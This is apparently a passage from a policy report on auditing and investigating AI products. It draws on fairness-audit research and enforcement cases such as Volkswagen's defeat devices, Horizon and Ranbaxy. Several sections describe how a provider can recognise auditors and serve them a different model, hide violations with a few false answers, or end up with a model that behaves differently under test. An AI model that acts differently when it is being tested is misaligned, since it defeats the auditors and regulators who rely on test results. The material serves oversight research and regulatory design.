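In the bank example the width is 2 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, or 100 percentage points, so the gap could be anywhere from 50 points in favour of men to 50 points in favour of women. To keep the gap within 10 points of the estimate, the auditor would have to ask about 90% of each group, which is 900 applicants, compared with ten for the cutoff rule.

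Few real models can fit every possible pattern, but the researchers reach the same conclusion for models that can memorise any sample up to a certain size and still predict well on other cases. They consider this ability typical of large models in use. They also tested four types of model on three small datasets and found that the audited gap could change more after the audit when the model was more flexible, though the effect was weaker on one dataset.

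Random sampling still gives an accurate estimate of the model that answered the questions, and the theorem only rules out a guarantee that the estimate will hold for the next model.

### Updates that preserve the audited value

Companies have good reasons to update their models, but a manipulation-proof audit may leave them little room to do so. In the cutoff example, the ten answers prevent the bank from changing any decision. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that Yan and Zhang's condition practically freezes the model.

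Under this scheme, the company can switch to a different kind of model if it first declares the new class to the auditor. The auditor then works out which models in that class have the same audited value as the old one, and the company may update to any of these. The number of labelled examples the auditor needs depends on how many different patterns the class can produce in how it treats the two groups. It also rises with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, so halving the margin quadruples the number of examples. If the class has unlimited flexibility, no number of examples is enough.

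In experiments, the researchers replaced a simple statistical model with a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 examples, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 on student data.

The method assumes that the company declares the class truthfully and stays within it. It suits a planned update that a regulator has to approve, but it does not help with the changes to Grok in January 2026, which the companies made within days and described only in general terms.

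### Providers that answer auditors differently

All these results assume that auditors and users face the same model. A provider that recognises the auditor can serve it a different model while changing nothing for users, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on scam advertisements in Japan. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms regulators used in its public advertising library and removed the advertisements those searches would find.

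Very few false answers may be enough to hide a violation. If an auditor asks 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, and the true gap is one percentage point above the legal limit, two false answers can bring the measured gap down to the limit.

One defence is to check the provider's answers against independent data for which the auditor already knows the right answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this fails if the provider knows which data the auditor has, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor must therefore keep the data secret.

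Secrecy helps only up to a point. In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, a provider could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. Increasing the number of questions to 5,000 shrank the gap it could hide towards zero in only one of four set-ups, a smile-recognition task. Good models make few mistakes on that task, so false answers stand out, whereas on harder tasks false answers look like ordinary errors. The researchers assume that the auditor's data are good enough never to incriminate an honest provider. They also assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider recognises every audit question and sees them all before answering.

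Godinot and colleagues make the auditor's questions harder to recognise. The provider and the auditor agree on a long list. The provider answers every question on it and commits to the answers cryptographically, and the auditor then retrieves a random selection without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes some check questions whose true answers it already has, for example from the provider's public service, so a false answer to any of these exposes the deception.

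The researchers simulated a provider that wanted to hide half of its racial gap on criminal-justice data. They assumed it would fail to recognise 80% of the check questions. With 50 check questions, the auditor's chance of catching the provider rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset with a very small gap and a small minority group, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

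Much of this gain comes from assuming that the provider wants an 80% chance of passing and falsifies extra answers to be safe. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could falsify the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check questions would catch it no more often. The provider also knows the full list of questions, so it can still behave better on those than on others. The list has to represent what users ask.

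### How far these results apply to chatbots

The proofs and experiments mostly concern models that answer yes or no. A chatbot answers in free text, but an auditor can label each answer as acceptable or harmful and treat the rate of harmful answers as μ. The labels will contain some errors, especially if another AI model assigns them.

The pessimistic results apply fairly well to chatbots. A chatbot can receive a practically unlimited number of different requests, so any audit covers a tiny share of them. When an audit estimates a rate, the range of values still possible afterward has a width of 1 minus the share of requests covered, which is almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. A provider can also use a filter to override selected answers without retraining the model, so the assumption that the system can produce any pattern of answers is more realistic for a chatbot than for a bank's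 income rule.

Random variation weakens the auditor's position further. Yan and Zhang rely on the company to repeat its earlier answers exactly, so that a single different answer exposes a switch. But a chatbot's answers vary even when the company hasn't switched the model. The auditor can therefore detect only a change in how often the chatbot gives each answer, which leaves the company more freedom than the theorem allows.

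The more hopeful results are harder to apply to chatbots. The cutoff example needed a precise description of every model the bank might use, and nobody can usefully narrow down the combinations of weights, prompt and filters a chatbot provider might release. Ajarra and Basu allow for models that answer partly at random, but leave language models to future work. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to work for other measures if the auditor can limit how much one answer affects the result. A rate of harmful answers meets this condition. The check questions are harder to adapt, because two honest answers to the same question may use different words.

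A permutation test can replace the exact comparison. The auditor sends the same questions on the same day from declared accounts and from accounts the provider cannot link to the auditor. Ofcom also planned to use unlinked accounts in some of its checks. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the provider may be treating the auditor differently, or it may have put the accounts in different trials. The auditor therefore needs several accounts of each kind with the same age, region and subscription.

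The theorems describe a provider that looks for the worst model that would still pass the audit. Routine updates are not made with that aim, and many audit results will probably remain roughly right after one. But the old answers cannot show which kind of update the provider has made, so the auditor has to test again, preferably without notice and with new questions drawn at random.

A full audit after every prompt edit would be impractical for a product that changes several times a week. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in the model's capabilities, a measured shift in its behaviour, or a change to certain components. A cheap monitor could detect the shift in behaviour. The regulator would have to decide how large a shift matters, and if it published that threshold, providers would also learn how much they could change without a new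 audit.

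## Lessons from software enforcement: Volkswagen, Microsoft, driving software and the Post Office

A provider that recognises an auditor's requests can pass an audit without improving what its users get. Volkswagen did this for years in emissions tests of its diesel cars, and when regulators became suspicious, it offered them a software update. Courts and regulators have also had to assess other software that its makers kept changing, including Windows, driving software and a Post Office accounting system. These cases show which methods of investigation worked on conventional software, although not all of those methods work on AI.

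### Volkswagen's recall and California's retest

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California requires a second one from its Air Resources Board (CARB). Both agencies relied on laboratory tests in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern and switched the exhaust controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US standards allowed. Volkswagen admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States had this software.

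Routine emissions tests did not reveal Volkswagen's deception. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to test some cars after production and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. In their study, published in May 2014, two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit, while a BMW diesel was able to meet its target, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could comply.

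CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. On 1 October 2014 its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, although supervisors knew the real cause. In December the company recalled nearly half a million cars. Michael Horn, the head of its American subsidiary, later told Congress that the repairs had all been software fixes, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016).

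At around the same time, Volkswagen used a software update to improve the cheat. In 2012 some cars had hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They decided to have the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen admitted that it told regulators and customers that an update in or around 2014 would improve the cars, and that it did not disclose this function. The admitted facts do not identify that update as the December recall, although the dates fit.

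CARB began testing recalled cars in May 2015, as it explained in a letter to Volkswagen that September. On the road, emissions had fallen somewhat but were still far too high. CARB then put the cars back on rollers and ran one phase of the standard test repeatedly, which departed from the pattern the software was written to recognize. Nitrogen oxides kept rising during the test, although the exhaust system was hot enough to remove them. Investigators can test a chatbot in a similar way by rewording a complainant's requests.

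By July 2015, both agencies had told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On 18 August, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB. The next day, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. The retest had ruled out Volkswagen's explanations, and the company could not sell the new cars without certificates.

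Regulators were less successful with the larger 3.0-litre engines. On 27 January 2015, CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had withheld approval, as it later did with the smaller engines, but it accepted Audi's explanation without measuring anything.

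After the September admission, CARB tested the larger engines itself, using a new screening method as well as the standard tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. It informed Volkswagen of these tests on 2 November (CARB, 2015), and the company publicly denied the same day that the engines contained forbidden software. On 19 November, Audi admitted to three undisclosed control functions and conceded that one was a defeat device. It made further admissions in 2016, so its November account was incomplete.

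Volkswagen's proposed repairs also needed approval. CARB rejected the company's plan for the 2.0-litre cars in January 2016 (CARB, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). In 2017 the agencies rejected a modification for manual-transmission Passats from model years 2012 to 2014. According to the EPA, Volkswagen could submit a revised version, but if the agencies rejected that too, the company could neither offer the modification to owners nor resell the Passats it bought back. This gave Volkswagen a financial reason to submit a repair that worked.

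A regulator of chatbots usually has no certificate to withhold, but it can refuse to close a case or to accept commitments until it has tested the fix. This puts less pressure on the company than a ban on selling next year's models, because the product can stay on the market in the meantime.

### Volkswagen employees destroy documents

As Volkswagen prepared to confess, its American lawyers drafted a litigation hold and sent it to a company lawyer in Germany on 26 August. Before the hold took effect there on 1 September, the German lawyer told engineers that it was coming and that they should check their documents. Several understood this as advice to delete them.

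About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. At least two asked staff at an outside engineering firm to delete theirs, and one supervisor obtained a hard drive that held his emails and asked his assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files forensically and reported the destruction to prosecutors. According to the Department of Justice, one of Volkswagen's three felony convictions was for obstruction of justice.

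The hold failed partly because employees knew about it before it took effect. An AI provider can avoid this by locking its stored models and logs before telling its engineers about the hold. Deleted weights may also be harder to recover than deleted emails. Emails often survive in other people's mailboxes, but a trial version of a model may exist only on the provider's own storage.

### Microsoft and the program that removed the browser

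In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, partly by tying the Internet Explorer browser to Windows. Microsoft replied that the browser was an inseparable part of Windows 98. The government's expert, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, tested this claim by writing a program to remove web browsing. In *Testimony of Edward W. Felten*, he told the court that web browsing could be removed without endangering Windows' other functions.

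Microsoft objected that Felten's program did not remove Internet Explorer. In a video presented by its executive James Allchin, the company argued that the browser's main components were still there and that users could still browse the web, according to a transcript in The Register (1999). The program did leave most of the shared code in place, because other parts of Windows used it. The two sides partly disagreed about whether "removing" a browser means deleting its code or stopping people from using it.

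A similar argument can arise over an image generator. A filter that blocks requests to undress people stops ordinary users from getting the images, but the model may still be able to make them. If the law forbids offering the function, a reliable filter may be enough, but if a court orders the provider to remove the ability, the provider may have to retrain the model, and the investigator has to test it with the filter switched off.

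Windows also changed during the dispute. Microsoft reported that Felten's program broke Windows Update, the service that delivers new software to users. Felten's side replied that Windows Update had worked with the program until Microsoft received a copy of the program and then changed the service. Felten revised the program. An expert whose test depends on a live service cannot rule out such a change, whatever the company's reason for it. Both sides should therefore agree on one fixed version of the software, record its hash and run their tests on it.

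Microsoft's video caused it more trouble than Felten's program did. One segment appeared to show that the program slowed Windows down, and Allchin had presented it as a continuous test on a single computer. The government's lawyer, David Boies, played the segment again in February 1999 and pointed out that a window title and the icons on the screen changed partway through. Allchin conceded that his staff had made mistakes in the filming. Microsoft recorded a new demonstration with government representatives watching and dropped the claim about speed.

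Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson based his conclusion on Felten's program, not on either video. In the *Findings of Fact* that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in November 1999, he found that Felten's revised version removed web browsing from Windows 98 without harming its other functions, and that Microsoft, with its knowledge of the code, could easily have produced a better version. He did not find that Microsoft had changed Windows Update to sabotage the program.

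Felten's method suits an AI product made of several components. An expert can remove a filter from a snapshot of the product, much as Felten removed the browser from Windows. The expert should also give the test code to the other side, as Felten did, so that the other side can look for faults. A company that demonstrates its own fix should film without cuts and identify every component on the screen. If the companies in the Amsterdam case had repeated Offlimits' prompts this way, the judge would have had more reason to trust the refusals they reported.

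### Tesla and updates that mend a safety defect

A modern car maker can change hundreds of thousands of cars overnight by sending software over a mobile network, whereas Microsoft had to persuade people to install a new version. In August 2021 the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Teslas that had crashed into parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In September Tesla sent an update to help its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark.

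On 12 October the agency wrote to Tesla asking why it had not filed a recall. Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days, even if it can repair the cars remotely. The agency also asked for a list of the cars that had received the update, the reasons for it, and the tests behind it. Less than three weeks later, Tesla filed a recall for a different over-the-air update, which corrected false collision warnings in 11,704 cars.

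A recall notice is a dated public record of the defect, the number of affected cars and the proposed repair. Without one, an owner may not know that the car behaved differently before a software update, and a crash investigator may unknowingly test a car whose software has changed since the crash. A provider that fixes a dangerous fault in a chatbot usually has no comparable duty to publish a notice, so the change may appear only in its release notes, if at all.

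Filing a recall does not prove that a repair works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update that added stronger warnings for inattentive Autopilot drivers. The following April, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its original investigation but opened another into whether the update was adequate. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off again. Two cars with the same software version could therefore have different protection, depending on their settings.

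### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. American drivers must generally stop while a school bus shows its red lights and stop sign. Waymo said it had already made improvements and was preparing more.

On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that cameras on the district's buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported that all of them had received the corrected software by 17 November, but the Austin cameras recorded more illegal passes afterwards.

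Like the video in the Amsterdam case, these later incidents disprove only a claim of complete success. If Waymo's cars illegally passed one stopped bus in 100 before the update and one in 1,000 after it, the update would have prevented nine out of ten violations, but new videos would still appear if the cars met enough buses. To measure the improvement, an investigator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered under each software version. Bus cameras that record only violations don't provide that number. The investigator also needs to know which version each car was running at the time, because some of the November incidents may have involved cars that had not yet received the final update.

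In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, opened its own investigation into the Austin incidents. According to its preliminary report, in one case that month the car prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on, and the worker wrongly answered no. Changing the software that recognises buses might not have prevented that error. Investigators of AI products should therefore also check whether people, such as content moderators or support staff, contributed to the result.

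The Austin district obtained its evidence without Waymo's cooperation and kept recording after each announced fix. A regulator that runs scheduled tests of a chatbot can do the same, and also knows how many requests produced no violation.

### China's rules on over-the-air updates

China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules on vehicle updates in February 2025 by telling manufacturers to register over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out. Updates involving automated driving functions need approval first, and a company that uses an update to correct a safety defect must treat it as a recall. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to keep records linking approved functions to software versions, but under the Chinese notice the authorities receive a description of the change before the cars receive the update.

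Requiring companies to register software changes before release makes it harder for them to hide a defect by replacing the software first and explaining later. But it can also delay urgent repairs and encourage companies to combine many changes in one large update, which makes it harder to identify the change that caused a new fault.

Registering every prompt edit in a chatbot would be as impractical as auditing each one. A regulator could require registration only for changes to the components under investigation and let the company make emergency repairs immediately, provided it reports them the same day. The authorities would still have to test the product, because a registered description can be false, as Audi's assurance to CARB was.

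### Three generations of Horizon

In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, an English court had to assess software that had been in use for almost 20 years. About 550 people, mostly sub-postmasters who ran local post offices, sued the Post Office. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, had shown shortfalls in their branch accounts, and the Post Office had demanded the money from them and prosecuted some for theft or false accounting. The claimants said faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls.

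Mr Justice Fraser assessed three versions of Horizon separately. He found that the first, Legacy Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The second, introduced in 2010, was slightly better but still had a significant number of faults, and was not reliable enough to justify the confidence the Post Office had expressed in it. He found the third, in use from 2017, far more robust. If the court had tested only the version in use at the time of the trial, it would have learned little about the system that had produced the earlier shortfalls.

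The evidence came mainly from technical records. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them, and separate tickets recording how staff had investigated individual problems. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the error log. After comparing these records, the experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 distinct bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

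In October 2019, after the trial hearings had ended, the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 more entries from the error log. These were earlier versions of documents, which the Post Office had said no longer existed because Fujitsu had overwritten them, but Fujitsu had kept them. A current entry might describe a fault as Fujitsu finally understood it, whereas the older versions could show what staff knew when a sub-postmaster complained. An investigator who hears that an AI provider has overwritten an old prompt or filter should therefore ask the provider's suppliers and check backups and code histories before accepting that it is gone.

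The Post Office's expert also tried to show statistically that bugs were very unlikely to have caused a claimant's losses. He spread the bugs' estimated financial effect across millions of monthly branch accounts. The judge rejected this approach, partly because it relied on doubtful assumptions about how often bugs occurred and whom they affected. A low average rate does not show that a particular branch was unaffected, especially if a bug appears only under certain conditions. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one in a million requests overall may do so far more often when users mention a particular drug.

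### The English presumption that computers work properly

Sub-postmasters who faced criminal charges were also at a disadvantage because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms and considered the requirement impractical and unnecessary.

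The presumption saves time when nobody seriously disputes a routine record. But a defendant who wants to challenge the presumption has to point to a fault, and the other side usually holds the records of faults. Sub-postmasters could report that Horizon's figures were wrong, but they could not search Fujitsu's error log to find out why. Over 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon evidence, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. In 2024 Parliament quashed many of these convictions by statute.

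From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on reforming the presumption. The ministry distinguished software-generated evidence from simpler digital material, such as text messages and photographs, for which a new reliability test might add cost without much benefit. The presumption was still in force at the start of 2026.

In an AI case, the presumption could help a provider that relies on its version log or output log, because software produces those records too. A reform could require the party relying on a log to disclose its known errors and past versions whenever the other side gives a reasonable ground for doubt. This would be easier than proving that every computer worked, and it would have given the sub-postmasters the disclosure they lacked.

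### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Investigators can read conventional code, although it may take a lot of work. *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (Patringenaru, 2017) describes a team that examined 900 versions of the software in Volkswagen's engine computers and found test-cheating information in 400. The code, labelled "acoustic condition" as if it controlled engine noise, compared the car's speed, distance and steering with up to ten test profiles. The team also found a cruder trick in the Fiat 500X, which ran its emissions controls for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many tests.

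Once investigators know such a rule, they can work out when it applied. One Horizon bug, known as Dalmellington, could record a single cash transfer several times if the user kept pressing Enter on a frozen screen. In 2015 it turned one transfer of £8,000 into four and created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then searched its records for the same pattern and found 112 occurrences over five years.

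An investigator mostly has to run a language model many times and estimate how often it recommends a double dose, because the weights contain no line of code for this advice and nobody can yet search them reliably for every request that would produce it. Some layers around the model are closer to conventional software. An engineer can usually read a router's rules, an age limit or a list of forbidden words, and trace a wrong result to one of them. But many filters are themselves trained models, so the investigator has to test them repeatedly too.

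Investigators of the older software also had better access to past versions. The researchers in the Volkswagen case downloaded engine code from the company's maintenance website and from car enthusiast forums. Felten could run Windows on his own computer. An investigator of a commercial chatbot depends on the provider for old versions.

Intent may also be harder to prove. Software that cleans a car's exhaust only when nobody is steering strongly suggests that someone wanted to deceive a test. But a language model can learn in training to respond differently to requests that look like tests, without any engineer having planned it. A difference in refusal rates would show that the model behaves differently under test, and the investigator would still need training records, internal messages or witnesses to find out whether anyone at the company intended it.

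## Lessons from drug and medical-device enforcement

Nobody can re-examine a tablet after a patient has swallowed it, so drug regulators make manufacturers keep a sample of nearly every batch and a record of how they made it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, also decides which changes to an approved drug need its permission. Few rules require developers of ordinary chatbots to keep old versions or get permission for changes.

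### From a complaint to a batch of tablets

Suppose a man faints after taking a blood-pressure tablet and reports the lot number on the bottle to the manufacturer. The number identifies the batch his tablet came from, and Part 211 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires that it let the company trace how it made and tested that batch. The company writes the number in its complaint file and looks up the batch record. *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (eCFR) requires the record to include dates, equipment, the exact batch of each ingredient, test results, copies of the labels, and the people who carried out and checked each significant step.

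If the record points to a bad shipment of an ingredient, the company must extend its investigation to every other batch that may be affected. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.196 Distribution records* (2012) requires the company to record each recipient's name and address, the date, the quantity and the lot number, so it can trace and recall the affected lots and leave the rest on sale.

The paperwork alone cannot show whether the tablets matched it, so section 211.170 requires the company to keep a reserve sample of each lot, and a separate sample of each lot of active ingredient it receives. An AI provider could similarly keep a snapshot of every version it releases.

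| | Reserve sample of a drug | Snapshot of an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | At least twice what all the required tests use up, not counting tests for sterility and fever-causing contaminants | One complete copy, plus a backup |
| Storage | Same or equivalent container, in the conditions stated on the label | Encrypted, with the server software needed to run it |
| Regular check | Staff look at samples from representative lots once a year for deterioration | Engineers start the copy once a year and repeat a saved set of requests |
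| Retention | Usually one year after the drug's expiry date | No general legal period |

A lot that expires in March 2028 would normally stay in storage until March 2029. The storage period is shorter for radioactive drugs. For some non-prescription drugs without an expiry date, it lasts three years from distribution.

A snapshot is in some ways better evidence than a reserve sample. A laboratory destroys tablets by testing them, and the rest slowly deteriorate, whereas an expert can run an exact copy of a model any number of times. A snapshot is also cheap to store, but the chips and server software needed to run it may become hard to find within a few years, so it would be worth checking each year that it still runs.

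A tablet contains the whole drug, but a copy of a chatbot's weights leaves out the filters, web pages and other services the chatbot depends on. With both products, the outcome can also depend on the user. A laboratory can establish that a tablet contained the right dose, but a patient may have fainted because he was also taking another medicine. A chatbot's answer can depend on what the user told it in earlier conversations.

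The retention period is harder to copy because a chatbot has no expiry date. One year after a version stops reaching users would be too short for many lawsuits. A regulator could tie the period to the time limit for bringing a claim and extend it when a complaint arrives.

Another FDA rule deals with companies that submit one product for testing and sell another. In the 1980s, some makers of generic drugs passed off the brand-name product as their own in the studies they needed for approval. FDA's *Retention Samples* explains that the study site should now keep samples of both the generic and the brand-name drug for five years. According to the FDA, the site must keep enough to repeat all the release tests five times. Missing samples are among the most common problems FDA inspectors find at these sites.

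An outside body that tests an AI model could keep a sealed copy of what it tested, or at least its hash. If the provider later released something different under the same name, the body could prove it. But neither would reveal a switch made before the test unless someone also checked what customers were getting.

### Which changes need permission

Drug companies often change a product after the FDA approves its new drug application (NDA). eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts these changes by how much harm they could do.

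| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before distributing the changed drug | A different formula, or a new method of sterilisation |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution | Equipment of a different design for making a protein drug |
| Moderate, in a category the FDA has designated | Notify the FDA, then distribute as soon as it receives the notice | A stronger warning, or an extra quality test |
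| Minimal | Report the change in the next annual report | An editorial correction to the label |

The company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change, whatever its category, before it distributes the drug. Annual reports must give the date of each change and the test data, so there is a record of even minor changes.

The third category covers many safety fixes. Suppose a manufacturer gets new evidence that its blood-pressure drug causes fainting when patients take it with a certain antibiotic. It can send the FDA a notice explaining the new warning and start using the revised label once the agency receives the notice. Patients get the warning without waiting for a review, and the notice records what changed, when and why. Some label changes still need prior approval, including most changes to the summary at the top of the prescribing information. If the FDA rejects a manufacturing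 change that is already in use, it can order the company to stop distributing the drugs made that way.

Drug rules also preserve evidence after a product is corrected. Section 211.122 requires manufacturers to destroy outdated labels so that nobody uses them by mistake, but specimens of those labels stay in the batch records. A chatbot provider could similarly delete a dangerous system prompt from its live servers and keep a copy in the snapshot it took before the patch.

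A company that is free to fix a product can also be held responsible for failing to fix it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a woman who had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued the manufacturer over its warning. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label, but the Supreme Court let the verdict in her favor stand because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's approval.

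A similar scheme for chatbots might let a provider add a filter against dangerous dosage advice immediately, if it sent the regulator the old and new rules the same day. The provider might have to give 30 days' notice before deploying new weights for a medical chatbot, but could report a spelling correction in a system prompt in its next periodic report.

It is hard to predict which changes to an AI product will be minor. Drug makers have long experience of how a new ingredient or machine affects a tablet, but a single line in a system prompt can have unexpected effects, as Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code did. A fix meant to improve safety can also do harm. A stronger warning rarely keeps anyone from getting a drug, but a stricter AI filter may block a patient's ordinary question about a prescription. A same-day notice for a new filter should therefore include how many harmless requests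 the filter blocks.

### Audit trails and inspections

These rules all depend on honest records. Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, issued in 1997, requires secure audit trails for many of the electronic records that drug and device companies keep. Whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, the software must record the date and time, and the earlier entry must remain readable. The company has to keep the audit trail as long as the record and let inspectors copy it. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but it still enforces the underlying rules on record-keeping.

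A version log shows changes to the product, while an audit trail shows changes to the company's records about it. If an analyst deleted a batch's failed purity test, tested another sample and saved the passing result, an inspector without an audit trail would see only the pass. Section 211.194 separately requires companies to keep complete data from every test and to have a second person review the original records.

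An AI provider could mislead a regulator in the same way by running a safety test five times and submitting only the best result. An audit trail would reveal the other four runs, as long as the provider's administrators could not switch it off. Part 11 does not require these trails to use hash chains.

Companies can also frustrate an investigation by keeping inspectors out. Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as "adulterated" if the owner or operator of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. The company then can't lawfully ship the drug across state lines, even if nothing is wrong with it. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. A company can ask for a different inspection date if it has a reasonable explanation.

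For AI products, a comparable law could bar a provider from offering a version while the provider withholds the records or snapshot a regulator has lawfully demanded. This would be a stronger incentive to comply than the Digital Services Act's fine of up to 1% of turnover. But a company that risks losing its main product may be afraid to challenge an excessive demand, so it would need a quick way to take the dispute to a judge.

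### Ranbaxy's stability tests

The case of Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers, shows how a company can appear to comply with a record-keeping rule while breaking it. In 2005 a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, told the FDA that the company was falsifying data. FDA inspectors found serious problems at its factories in Paonta Sahib and Dewas in 2006 and 2008. In September 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 of Ranbaxy's generic drugs, and in 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib.

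Some of the false data concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug remains good until its expiry date. A company stores samples in controlled conditions and tests them at set intervals, perhaps after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary later admitted that the company had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it had reported. The company had also done some tests on the same day, or within a few days, when they should have been months apart. It had kept some samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods, rather than at the temperature and humidity the approved programme required.

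Anyone who read only the annual reports would have seen tests at the proper intervals. An AI provider that promised to test a fix every month for six months could similarly run all six tests in one afternoon. It would then have six results for the latest version and none for the versions users had in the earlier months. A regulator should ask for the original test files, with the hash of the version tested and a time stamp from outside the company.

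In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the decree, it could not make drugs for the American market at certain factories until those factories met the rules. It also had to hire an outside expert to audit the data in its applications, withdraw any application that contained false data and set up an office of data reliability. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony counts and agreed to pay $500 million, with $150 million for criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims.

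The decree did not correct the whole company at once. In January 2014, FDA inspectors at another Ranbaxy factory, in Toansa, found that staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results and had not reported the failures. The FDA then extended the decree to that factory. An AI provider that has corrected its records for one product may still be keeping unreliable records for another, so a settlement should let the regulator inspect both.

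### Closing a warning letter

The FDA had sent Ranbaxy warning letters in 2006 and 2008. A warning letter lists apparent violations and normally gives the company 15 working days to explain how it will correct them. For warning letters issued since September 2009, the agency can send a close-out letter once it has verified the corrections, usually through another inspection. The company's promise to make the corrections, or its statement that it has made them, is not enough. If a violation cannot be corrected, the FDA does not issue a close-out letter.

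Under a similar procedure, Ofcom would have had to test X's fix for its age checks, and state whether it worked, before setting aside part of its case.

Even a verified correction is easier to undo in a chatbot than in a factory. Moving a production line takes planning, but an engineer can reverse a prompt change the same evening. A close-out for an AI product should therefore identify the version tested and the later changes that require a new test. The close-out also leaves open whether a court can still act once a violation has stopped. The US Federal Trade Commission lost on that question to the drug company Shire ViroPharma in 2019.

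### Repeated fixes to the Therac-25

The FDA's best-known software case involved the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), announced repairs before it understood the fault. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 article.

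After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a switch that reported the position of a turntable inside the machine and modified that part of the system. AECL then claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never established that the switch caused the accident. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient's injuries after a treatment that December, the company replied that the machine could not have caused them.

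In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. Engineers again failed to reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use, where it gave another patient an overdose in April. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to trigger the fault. If the operator entered the wrong type of beam and corrected it within about eight seconds, the software missed the correction. Earlier testers had probably typed too slowly. As an immediate remedy, AECL had hospitals disable the arrow key used to go back and edit.

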